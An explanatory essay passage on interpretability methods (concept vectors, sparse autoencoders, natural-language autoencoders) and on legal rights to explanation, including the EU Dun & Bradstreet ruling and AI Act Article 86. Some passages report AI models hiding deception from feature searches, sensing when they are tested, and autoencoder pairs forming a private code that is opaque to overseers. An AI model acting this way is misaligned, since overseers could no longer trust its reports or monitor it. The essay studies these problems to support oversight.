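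A supporter could reply that the clerk might learn what the activations mean. Suppose the clerk collects the pictures that activate node 41 most strongly and finds that they all have a bar across the top. The clerk can then tell the sender that the network classified the 1 as a 7 mainly because it treated the short stroke at the top as a bar. The sender can understand this explanation and act on it. It uses one activation and two weights from the 102,692 numbers in the readout, along with a concept the clerk got from looking at pictures.

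## Concept-level descriptions and whether they are faithful

The clerk's explanation about the short stroke and the bar is clear, but it may still mislead the sender. Node 41 contributed 1.9 of the 2.5 points by which 7 beat 1. If the clerk sets the node to zero and finishes the calculation again, 7 still wins by 0.6, so the network would have answered 7 even without its bar detector. But if node 90, which contributed another 0.8 points, also responds to the stroke, erasing the stroke would remove both contributions and 7 would lose by 0.2. The clerk needs to check whether node 90 responds to the stroke before advising the sender to leave it out.

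An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the network computes. A readable but false account of the network is no better than Jon's lecture about black holes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls the translation of internal signals into meaningful concepts "a critical bottleneck".

### A direction for "striped"

Kim and colleagues used concept activation vectors to calculate their scores for "picture" and "caption", which matched what their networks relied on. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of other pictures, run them all through the network and record the activations in one layer. A program then fits a linear classifier, which separates the two groups with a straight line, or its equivalent when there are more than two nodes.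 The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to that line, pointing towards the striped pictures.

Suppose a layer has two nodes, with activations a1 and a2. Two striped pictures produce the activations (3, 1) and (4, 3), and two other pictures produce (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then 2·a1 − a2 is 5 for both striped pictures and 0 for the other two. The best dividing line is 2·a1 − a2 = 2.5, and v is (2, −1).

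The next step is to find out whether the network's score for "zebra" depends on this direction. Suppose the rest of the network calculates the score as

h = a1 + 3·ReLU(a2 − 2)

For a picture x, the gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast the score h(x) rises with each activation. Multiplying the gradient by v, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the sensitivity ∇h(x)·v, which is how fast h(x) rises when the activations move in the "striped" direction. For a zebra picture with activations (4, 1), the ReLU term is zero, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 1·2 + 0·(−1) = 2. For one with activations (4, 4), the gradient is (1, 3) and the sensitivity is 1·2 + 3·(−1) = −1. If three of four zebra pictures resemble the first and one resembles the second, the sensitivity is positive for 75% of them, and this share is the concept's score.

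The score counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a network whose zebra score rises by a tiny amount with stripes in every picture would get 100%. If all the striped pictures show animals on grass, v may stand for grass. A classifier will also find some direction for any two groups of pictures, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many different sets of comparison pictures, and rejected a concept if its scores did not differ reliably from 50%.

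A classifier can also pick up information that the network has but never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes a test called amnesic probing, which removes the concept's direction from the activations and checks whether the output changes. For the picture with activations (4, 1), we subtract 1.4 times v, which leaves (1.2, 2.4). Now 2·a1 − a2 is 0, as it was for the pictures without stripes, and the zebra score falls from 4 to 2.4. This fall suggests that the network uses the concept, but the subtraction also raised the second activation from 1 to 2.4, which switched on the ReLU term, so the test doesn't isolate the concept's effect. If the score had stayed the same, the network might have had a second copy of the information elsewhere.

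### A dictionary that nobody wrote

With concept activation vectors, somebody has to think of "striped" first. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without a list of concepts to start from. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It takes in the activations x of one layer and computes

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

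x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than x, and x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x from them. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_d, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. One published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 turns 768 activations into 24,576 features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that about 74 of these features are active at a time. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

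The penalty makes the list shorter but less accurate. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length 1 and a correct activation of 1, can reconstruct x. If f is the activation, the loss is (1 − f)² + λ·f. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 at the correct value but lowest at f = 0.9, where it is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so the autoencoder learns an activation 10% too low. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

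A more serious distortion can make a feature's label misleading. Training penalizes two active features more than one, so it can merge a general feature into a specific one. In the survey's example, a feature seems to respond to words that start with S but stays at zero for "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represents the first letter. Someone who trusted the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the S. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, between 10% and 50% of the features may also be dead, meaning they almost never activate.

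Features still seem easier to read than nodes, which often respond to several unrelated things because of superposition. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in DINOv3, one of the vision models from the experiment in which people clicked on pictures. The features came from a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder variant that reconstructs the output of part of a network from that part's input. For each of 100 random nodes and 100 random features, an image generator made four pictures that activated it. The language model GPT-5.4 then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly the four pictures shared a concept.

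| | Average rating | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2.24 | 28% |
| Transcoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

The difference is large, but this was a small pilot study and no person rated the nodes. In another part of the study, four people rated pictures of features, and their average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, a wider gap than the one between nodes and features. The ratings measure only whether the pictures have something nameable in common, not whether DINOv3 uses it.

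Even a good label may apply to only part of a feature's activation range. Zhou and colleagues found a feature that activated most strongly on pictures of tennis balls. At lower activations, the pictures mostly showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Researchers who label features by their strongest examples would call this one "tennis ball" and misread many of its weaker activations.

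### Other runs and untrained networks

According to the survey, when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same activations with different random starting weights, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. This suggests that the features are not simply there in the network, because then every training run should find the same ones.

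This can happen without either autoencoder making a mistake. Suppose one learned the features "red", with the direction (1, 0), and "square", with the direction (0, 1). The other learned "red square", with the direction (0.71, 0.71). Both can reconstruct the activations (1, 1), the first as "red" and "square" at 1 each, and the second as "red square" at 1.41. Either description could help someone who wants to know what is in the picture. But a researcher who claims that the network has a separate concept of red squares should worry if only one of the two autoencoders learned it. The survey recommends treating an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate breakdown among several.

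Another doubt comes from untrained networks. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on networks whose weights were still random. Automatic tests rated the features about as readable as those from trained networks. This can happen because even random weights turn the word "Texas" into a consistent pattern of numbers. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and a labelling program can correctly describe the feature as responding to "Texas", even though the network has learned nothing about the state.

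The result is a good reason not to accept a high readability score as evidence that a network has learned a concept, but it does not count against experiments that change a feature and check the output. When researchers suppressed the "Texas" nodes in a trained Llama model, the model named the capitals of other states, which a random network could not do. The survey suggests three checks of this kind. Removing a feature should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the associated behaviour, and it should not affect other concepts.

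An explanation can pass such tests and still be incomplete. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and co-authors explained how small networks learn group operations, a general kind of arithmetic that includes adding hours on a clock and combining rotations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that covered them. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers had every value from the beginning.

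### What the features leave out

The transcoder that Zhou and colleagues used accounts for 85% of the variation in its target, so its features don't capture the other 15%. Small gaps like this add up when researchers replace many parts of a network at once. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers replaced a large part of every layer in an 18-layer language model with a readable substitute made of features. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the texts.

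Researchers can make the substitute match the original exactly on a particular text by adding the missing amounts back in and copying the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. This makes the description in terms of features exact but less readable, because the amounts added back are numbers without labels, like those in a full readout.

A partial account may be enough. A person who asks why a model named Austin as a capital can be satisfied with "Texas" and "say a capital" if suppressing those features changes the answer as expected. Incompleteness is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know that a model does *not* do something. If researchers search the features for signs of deception and find none, deception could still exist in the part that the features do not cover, and the substitute might also work differently from the original.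 The survey therefore advises researchers to state how much they examined, for example that they found no deception among the 10% of parts with the most influence on the output.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

A description that is faithful for one sentence may stop being faithful when the wording changes slightly. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five open-weight model families. They compared the 20 strongest features for a word in an ordinary sentence with the 20 strongest after rewording the text before that word. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. For example, two lists that share 12 features contain 28 distinct features, so their overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. The table gives the results for the layer with the lowest overlap.

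| Model and tool | One word replaced by a synonym | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.27 means the lists share eight or nine of their 20 features, and an overlap of 0.05 means they share about two. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff highlight are for the GPT-2 autoencoder, which did worse than any other tool they tested.

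The numbers also come from a search over possible activations rather than from real sentences. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings, took the smallest box that contained them, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If two rewordings produced the activations (1, 5) and (4, 2), the box would also contain (4, 5), which perhaps no sentence produces. In their most striking example, a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, the rewording was as mild as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and the search found a point at which all four features related to biology had dropped out of the top eight. This shows that the features can change this much inside the box, but it doesn't show that changing "someone" to "somebody" would mislead a safety auditor.

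Ladner and Althoff's theorem is about a program that checks one layer at a time. The program takes a layer, its readable substitute and a box of possible inputs, and tries to confirm that each output value of the substitute stays within some amount δ of the layer's. They prove that any δ the program confirms holds for all of the infinitely many points in the box. Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not show that faithful descriptions are impossible.

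Suppose a layer outputs x, its substitute outputs 0.9·x, and x can be anything from 2 to 4. The difference is 0.1·x, so it is at most 0.4. A cruder method could work out the two ranges separately, as 2 to 4 and 1.8 to 3.6, and conclude only that the difference is at most 2.2, which is correct but too loose to be useful. The program's bounds are also loose, though less so, and it can therefore fail to confirm a small δ even when the substitute is that accurate.

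The theorem assumes that the box contains all the inputs that matter. It doesn't cover a whole model, because linking the layers would require showing that everything coming out of one layer's box fits into the next. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, the boxes were about five times too small for this. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the feature labels are correct.

Training the same autoencoder with the program's checks in mind reduced the smallest δ that the program could confirm by about 90%, and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the program could still only guarantee that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself may be responsible, because replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. If a network reacts differently to two wordings, a faithful description of it should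 change too. A substitute that listed the same harmless features for every sentence would be worthless, even though its features would overlap perfectly.

### Activations put into words

A feature's label is usually only a few words long, and a person may have to read dozens of labels to interpret a single activation pattern. In 2026 researchers made progress with models that write a description of the whole pattern instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, introduced the best-known method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

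A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one layer as input in place of a word, and writes a short text about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, as with a sparse autoencoder, but the activations are described in English instead of as a list of features. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

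Some of the descriptions were useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The idea that the user's first language was really Russian kept appearing in the descriptions, and this led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In an experiment, the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

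But the verbaliser also makes things up. Its description of a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method cannot prevent this, because a description can identify a pattern of activations without saying anything true about what the pattern does. They imagine a description that makes two claims: that the pattern goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the pattern from the first claim alone. If so, replacing the second with a false account of the pattern's purpose would not make the reconstruction worse.

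Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements support this. They deleted claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting one about something unrelated, so a false claim could still help the reconstruction if its subject was close to the right one. The share of invented claims also stayed about the same throughout training. Nobody could run the same test on claims about the model's reasoning, because those can't be checked by reading the input text.

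Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods, as they did with the training data and the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is good advice for behaviour that researchers can test in other ways, but that there may be no other way to test for a hidden belief. For example, a model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic, which is some evidence that the descriptions were accurate. However, the same would happen if the activations encoded only that a prompt looked artificial.

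A verbaliser may also get its answers from somewhere other than the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Li and co-authors, who found that the text of the conversation is enough to solve the existing tests for verbalisers. They also found that a verbaliser's descriptions often reflect its own stored knowledge instead of the other model's. For instance, a verbaliser could name Austin as the capital of Texas from its own training, whether or not the activations contained the answer. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a verbaliser and a reconstructor trained together can also develop a private code, in which certain wordings carry information only for that pair. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposes the code, because the replacement cannot decode it.

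Researchers are working on these faults. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from the activations, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which a person can also read. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general content and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method. This makes the descriptions more accurate about the model's input, but doesn't show what the model did with it. The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a system that must compress the activations into a short list of concepts before a second model can answer questions about them. According to the essay, such lists are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they undo superposition.

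Evidence is mixed on whether descriptions in words help to find problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than those with other tools. But the survey reports that activation oracles, a related kind of model that answers questions about activations, gave such agents no clear advantage.

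### Patterns that people cannot see

All these methods look for something a person can name, but a network may rely on patterns that people do not notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and co-authors demonstrated this with small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships. They changed the pixels of each training picture very slightly so that an existing network would assign it to a different class, then relabelled the picture as that class. A person would see, for example, an ordinary dog labelled "cat".

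They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. If the tiny changes had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than chance, which is 10%. It got 63% right when the new labels were random. In a harder version, they gave each class its own wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, had the same one, and anything visible in a picture pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 44% right. It must have learned from patterns that people overlook but that also occur in ordinary pictures and help predict what those pictures show.

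If a network classifies a picture as a cat partly because of such patterns, "it has whiskers and pointed ears" may be a clear explanation but leave out much of the real reason. A full readout would include the patterns, but nobody reading it would recognise them.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Gabriel Goh showed that faint traces of visible features could account for part of the 63%, though not for the 44%. Preetum Nakkiran constructed tiny changes that mislead a network without containing any useful pattern, so not every error of this type is evidence of a hidden pattern. In 2023 Ang Li and co-authors reported that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. The patterns may therefore have more to do with one training method than with cats and dogs.

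People are also slightly sensitive to such changes. In another study from 2023, researchers showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked which looked more like a cat, whether or not either picture showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" a little more often than chance, although the changes were very hard to see. That is still far less than being able to name the pattern.

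Developers can also make a network rely less on these patterns. Ilyas and co-authors produced a second set of training pictures with most of the patterns removed. A network trained on that set classified about 85% of normal pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for one trained on the originals.

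## What counts as an explanation in law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had to decide whether a company can explain a credit score by handing over its formula or by describing every step of the calculation. The case began when a woman in Austria, identified as CK in the judgment, asked a company to explain her score.

### A contract for ten euros a month

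A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract with CK that would have cost 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated assessment of CK's creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When a significant decision is based solely on automated processing, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

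The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had sent her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that she could not understand from this how the company had produced the score.

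That ruling was final, but CK still received nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the company had done its duty. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
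- the value CK received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value

With these, CK could have recalculated her score, much as a person can redo the forward pass of a small network. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone.

The Vienna court wanted such a check because it suspected that the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK was wrong. According to that information, her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. In 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

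### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of all the steps counts as an explanation, because they are not concise and intelligible enough.

The judges started with the word "meaningful", which differs between translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words that mean "useful", and the Romanian version uses one that means "relevant". The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They also noted that the GDPR requires companies to inform people in clear and plain language and gives people the right to contest an automated decision. Someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't make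 full use of that right. The judges concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation".

A company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a way that lets people understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. One suitable method, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

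Suppose a lender starts everyone at 600 points, subtracts 40 for each late payment, adds 10 for each year in the current job, and accepts anyone with at least 500. An applicant with four late payments and two years in the job gets 600 − 160 + 20 = 460, so the lender refuses. The lender could explain that one fewer late payment, or four more years in the job, would have been enough. The applicant can understand this without seeing the formula.

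An explanation of this kind can be true and still omit the most important factor. Suppose the lender also adds 40 points for men, and the applicant is a woman. A man with the same record would have got the loan, but the lender has a strong incentive to mention only the late payments. Under the ruling, it would also have to tell her that it used her sex.

The ruling is the closest thing in law to a direct answer to the superinterpretability claim. A full readout of a large network is a complex formula with a description of every step, and a company that handed it over would not have explained its decision under the GDPR. Under the ruling, as on the epistemic view, an explanation has to be something its audience can understand. But the judges were deciding what a company owes a person, and did not have to decide what understanding is. If the EU changed the GDPR to accept formulas, CK would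 not understand her score any better. A short formula could still count as an explanation, because many applicants could follow the lender's three-part sum or another credit model with a few readable inputs.

### Trade secrets and a second reader

Dun & Bradstreet's trade secrets do not automatically defeat CK's request. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

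The formula is therefore useful even though it is not an explanation. CK needs a short account that she can understand and contest, while a judge or an expert may need the formula to check whether that account is true. The Court of Justice also said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the actual profiling and the score CK received. The Court left the Vienna court to settle the facts and apply the ruling.

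### A right that has started without most of its rules

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including systems used in employment, education and credit. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

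Article 86 can apply even when a person made the final decision. Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants, and a manager studies the ranking before rejecting one of them. The GDPR's right may not apply, because the decision was not based solely on automated processing. Article 86 would still let the applicant ask what part the ranking played.

However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore questions how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR, but concludes that it could still be useful. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in CK's case should also apply to Article 86. It says an explanation should tell people enough to recognise a breach of the AI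 Act and complain about it. This reading is plausible, but the judgment interprets only the GDPR. BEUC wants official guidelines because it fears the right could otherwise become a formality.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act took effect. But in July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the main rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Even after that date, the Act will generally not cover a system that was already in use before it unless the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities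 have until August 2030 to comply.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a circular about lenders that use complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, these lenders must still disclose the "specific principal reasons" for a refusal.

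The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the 67 documents affected included a related circular about sample forms for refusal notices. But a circular only interprets the law, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. The law firm Mitchell Sandler wrote in its *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025) that the ideas in the 2022 circular were not new.

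Someone who knows the whole formula may still have to choose a comparison group to find the principal reason. Take the applicant with four late payments and two years in the job, and leave out the points for men. Suppose successful applicants average one late payment and eight years in the job. Compared with them, the applicant lost 120 points for late payments and 60 for the short time in the job, so late payments are the principal reason. But if all applicants together average three late payments and seven years, the losses are 40 and 50 points, and the short time in the job is the principal reason. The formula does not determine which group the lender should use.

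### Convincing reasons for any decision

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that demands for explanations could backfire. In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, a talk from before the judgment, he predicted that if a badly written law required "algorithmic transparency", banks would let customers download a file of several gigabytes with every arithmetic operation behind a loan decision, which would comply with the law but satisfy nobody. Lee sees an explanation as a kind of short algorithm whose steps follow rules that society accepts.

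The Court of Justice has since ruled out the gigabyte file as an explanation under the GDPR. But Lee also predicted that a law with real force would lead companies to train AI systems to justify any decision. One network would receive the facts of a case and the decision, and write a justification of no more than a dozen steps. Another would try to tell whether a person or a machine had written it. Training the two against each other would make the justifications more convincing, whether or not they had anything to do with how the decision was made. People would then find it very hard to get a decision overturned.

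Lee notes that people also justify their decisions after the fact. In one study, Israeli judges were less likely to grant parole the longer it had been since their last meal break, yet Lee expects any of them could have given a sensible reason for each refusal. Other researchers dispute the study, partly because the order of the cases may not have been random, but the general point does not depend on the study.

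CK's case suggests that Lee's worry is realistic. If the Vienna court's suspicion is correct, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a simple account that did not match the actual profiling, without needing a specially trained AI. The GDPR now requires an account of what the company "actually applied", so an invented justification is unlawful but not easy to detect.

An explanation of what would have changed the result is easier to test than a general account of the reasons. If the lender tells the applicant that three late payments would have been acceptable, a regulator with access to the model can change the number to three and see whether the model accepts the application. But this test would not reveal that the lender had also used the applicant's sex. The regulator needs the list of inputs to find that out, so access to the model's values can protect people from misleading explanations even if the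 values don't explain anything to them.

### Judging the use instead of the mechanism

Some researchers think regulators should rely less on explanations of how a system works. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence about a model's internals can be valuable, but they consider it a fallacy to make such evidence the decisive condition for using a system. They compare AI systems to surgeons, whom society allows to operate without a theory of how their brains reach each decision. Society relies instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

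They also argue that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it. In one medical study they cite, researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal values much better than the model's answers reflected them, with a gap of 53 percentage points. Approval should also be for a particular use, because AI systems can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment with consultants, AI improved their work on many tasks, but those who used it on one complex management problem were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution.

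Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for using a system in areas such as credit or medicine. They also rate how well existing rules in several fields cover each condition.

| Condition | Credit | Medicine | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval covers a defined use | High | High | Medium |
| Others can check the results | Medium | High | Low |
| Someone monitors the system after release | Low | Low | Low |
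| A named party is responsible | High | High | High |
| People can obtain reasons and appeal | High | Medium | Low |
| Someone can withdraw the system | Medium | Medium | Low |

Konrad and colleagues offer their ratings of the rules for American lenders, medical devices and courts as an illustration, not a measurement. Some data support the low rating for monitoring in medicine. A 2024 review found a prospective study of performance after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 approved AI devices.

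Each of the six conditions scores 1 if the system meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A system that meets only five conditions therefore scores 0 and should not go into use. This prevents a company from making up for a missing appeals process with excellent test results.

The comparison with surgeons has limits. A surgeon who passes a difficult exam will rarely fail at something much easier, but Konrad and colleagues themselves stress that AI systems do fail in this way. They also report that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. In response, they propose using several independent kinds of evaluator and continuing to monitor the system after its release. They accept that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to detect hidden aims, but deny that it should be required for every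 use.

The proposal still requires explanations, because one of the six conditions is that people can obtain reasons and appeal. A credit model could pass every outside test and still score 0 if the lender could give a refused applicant only a printout of the model's weights.
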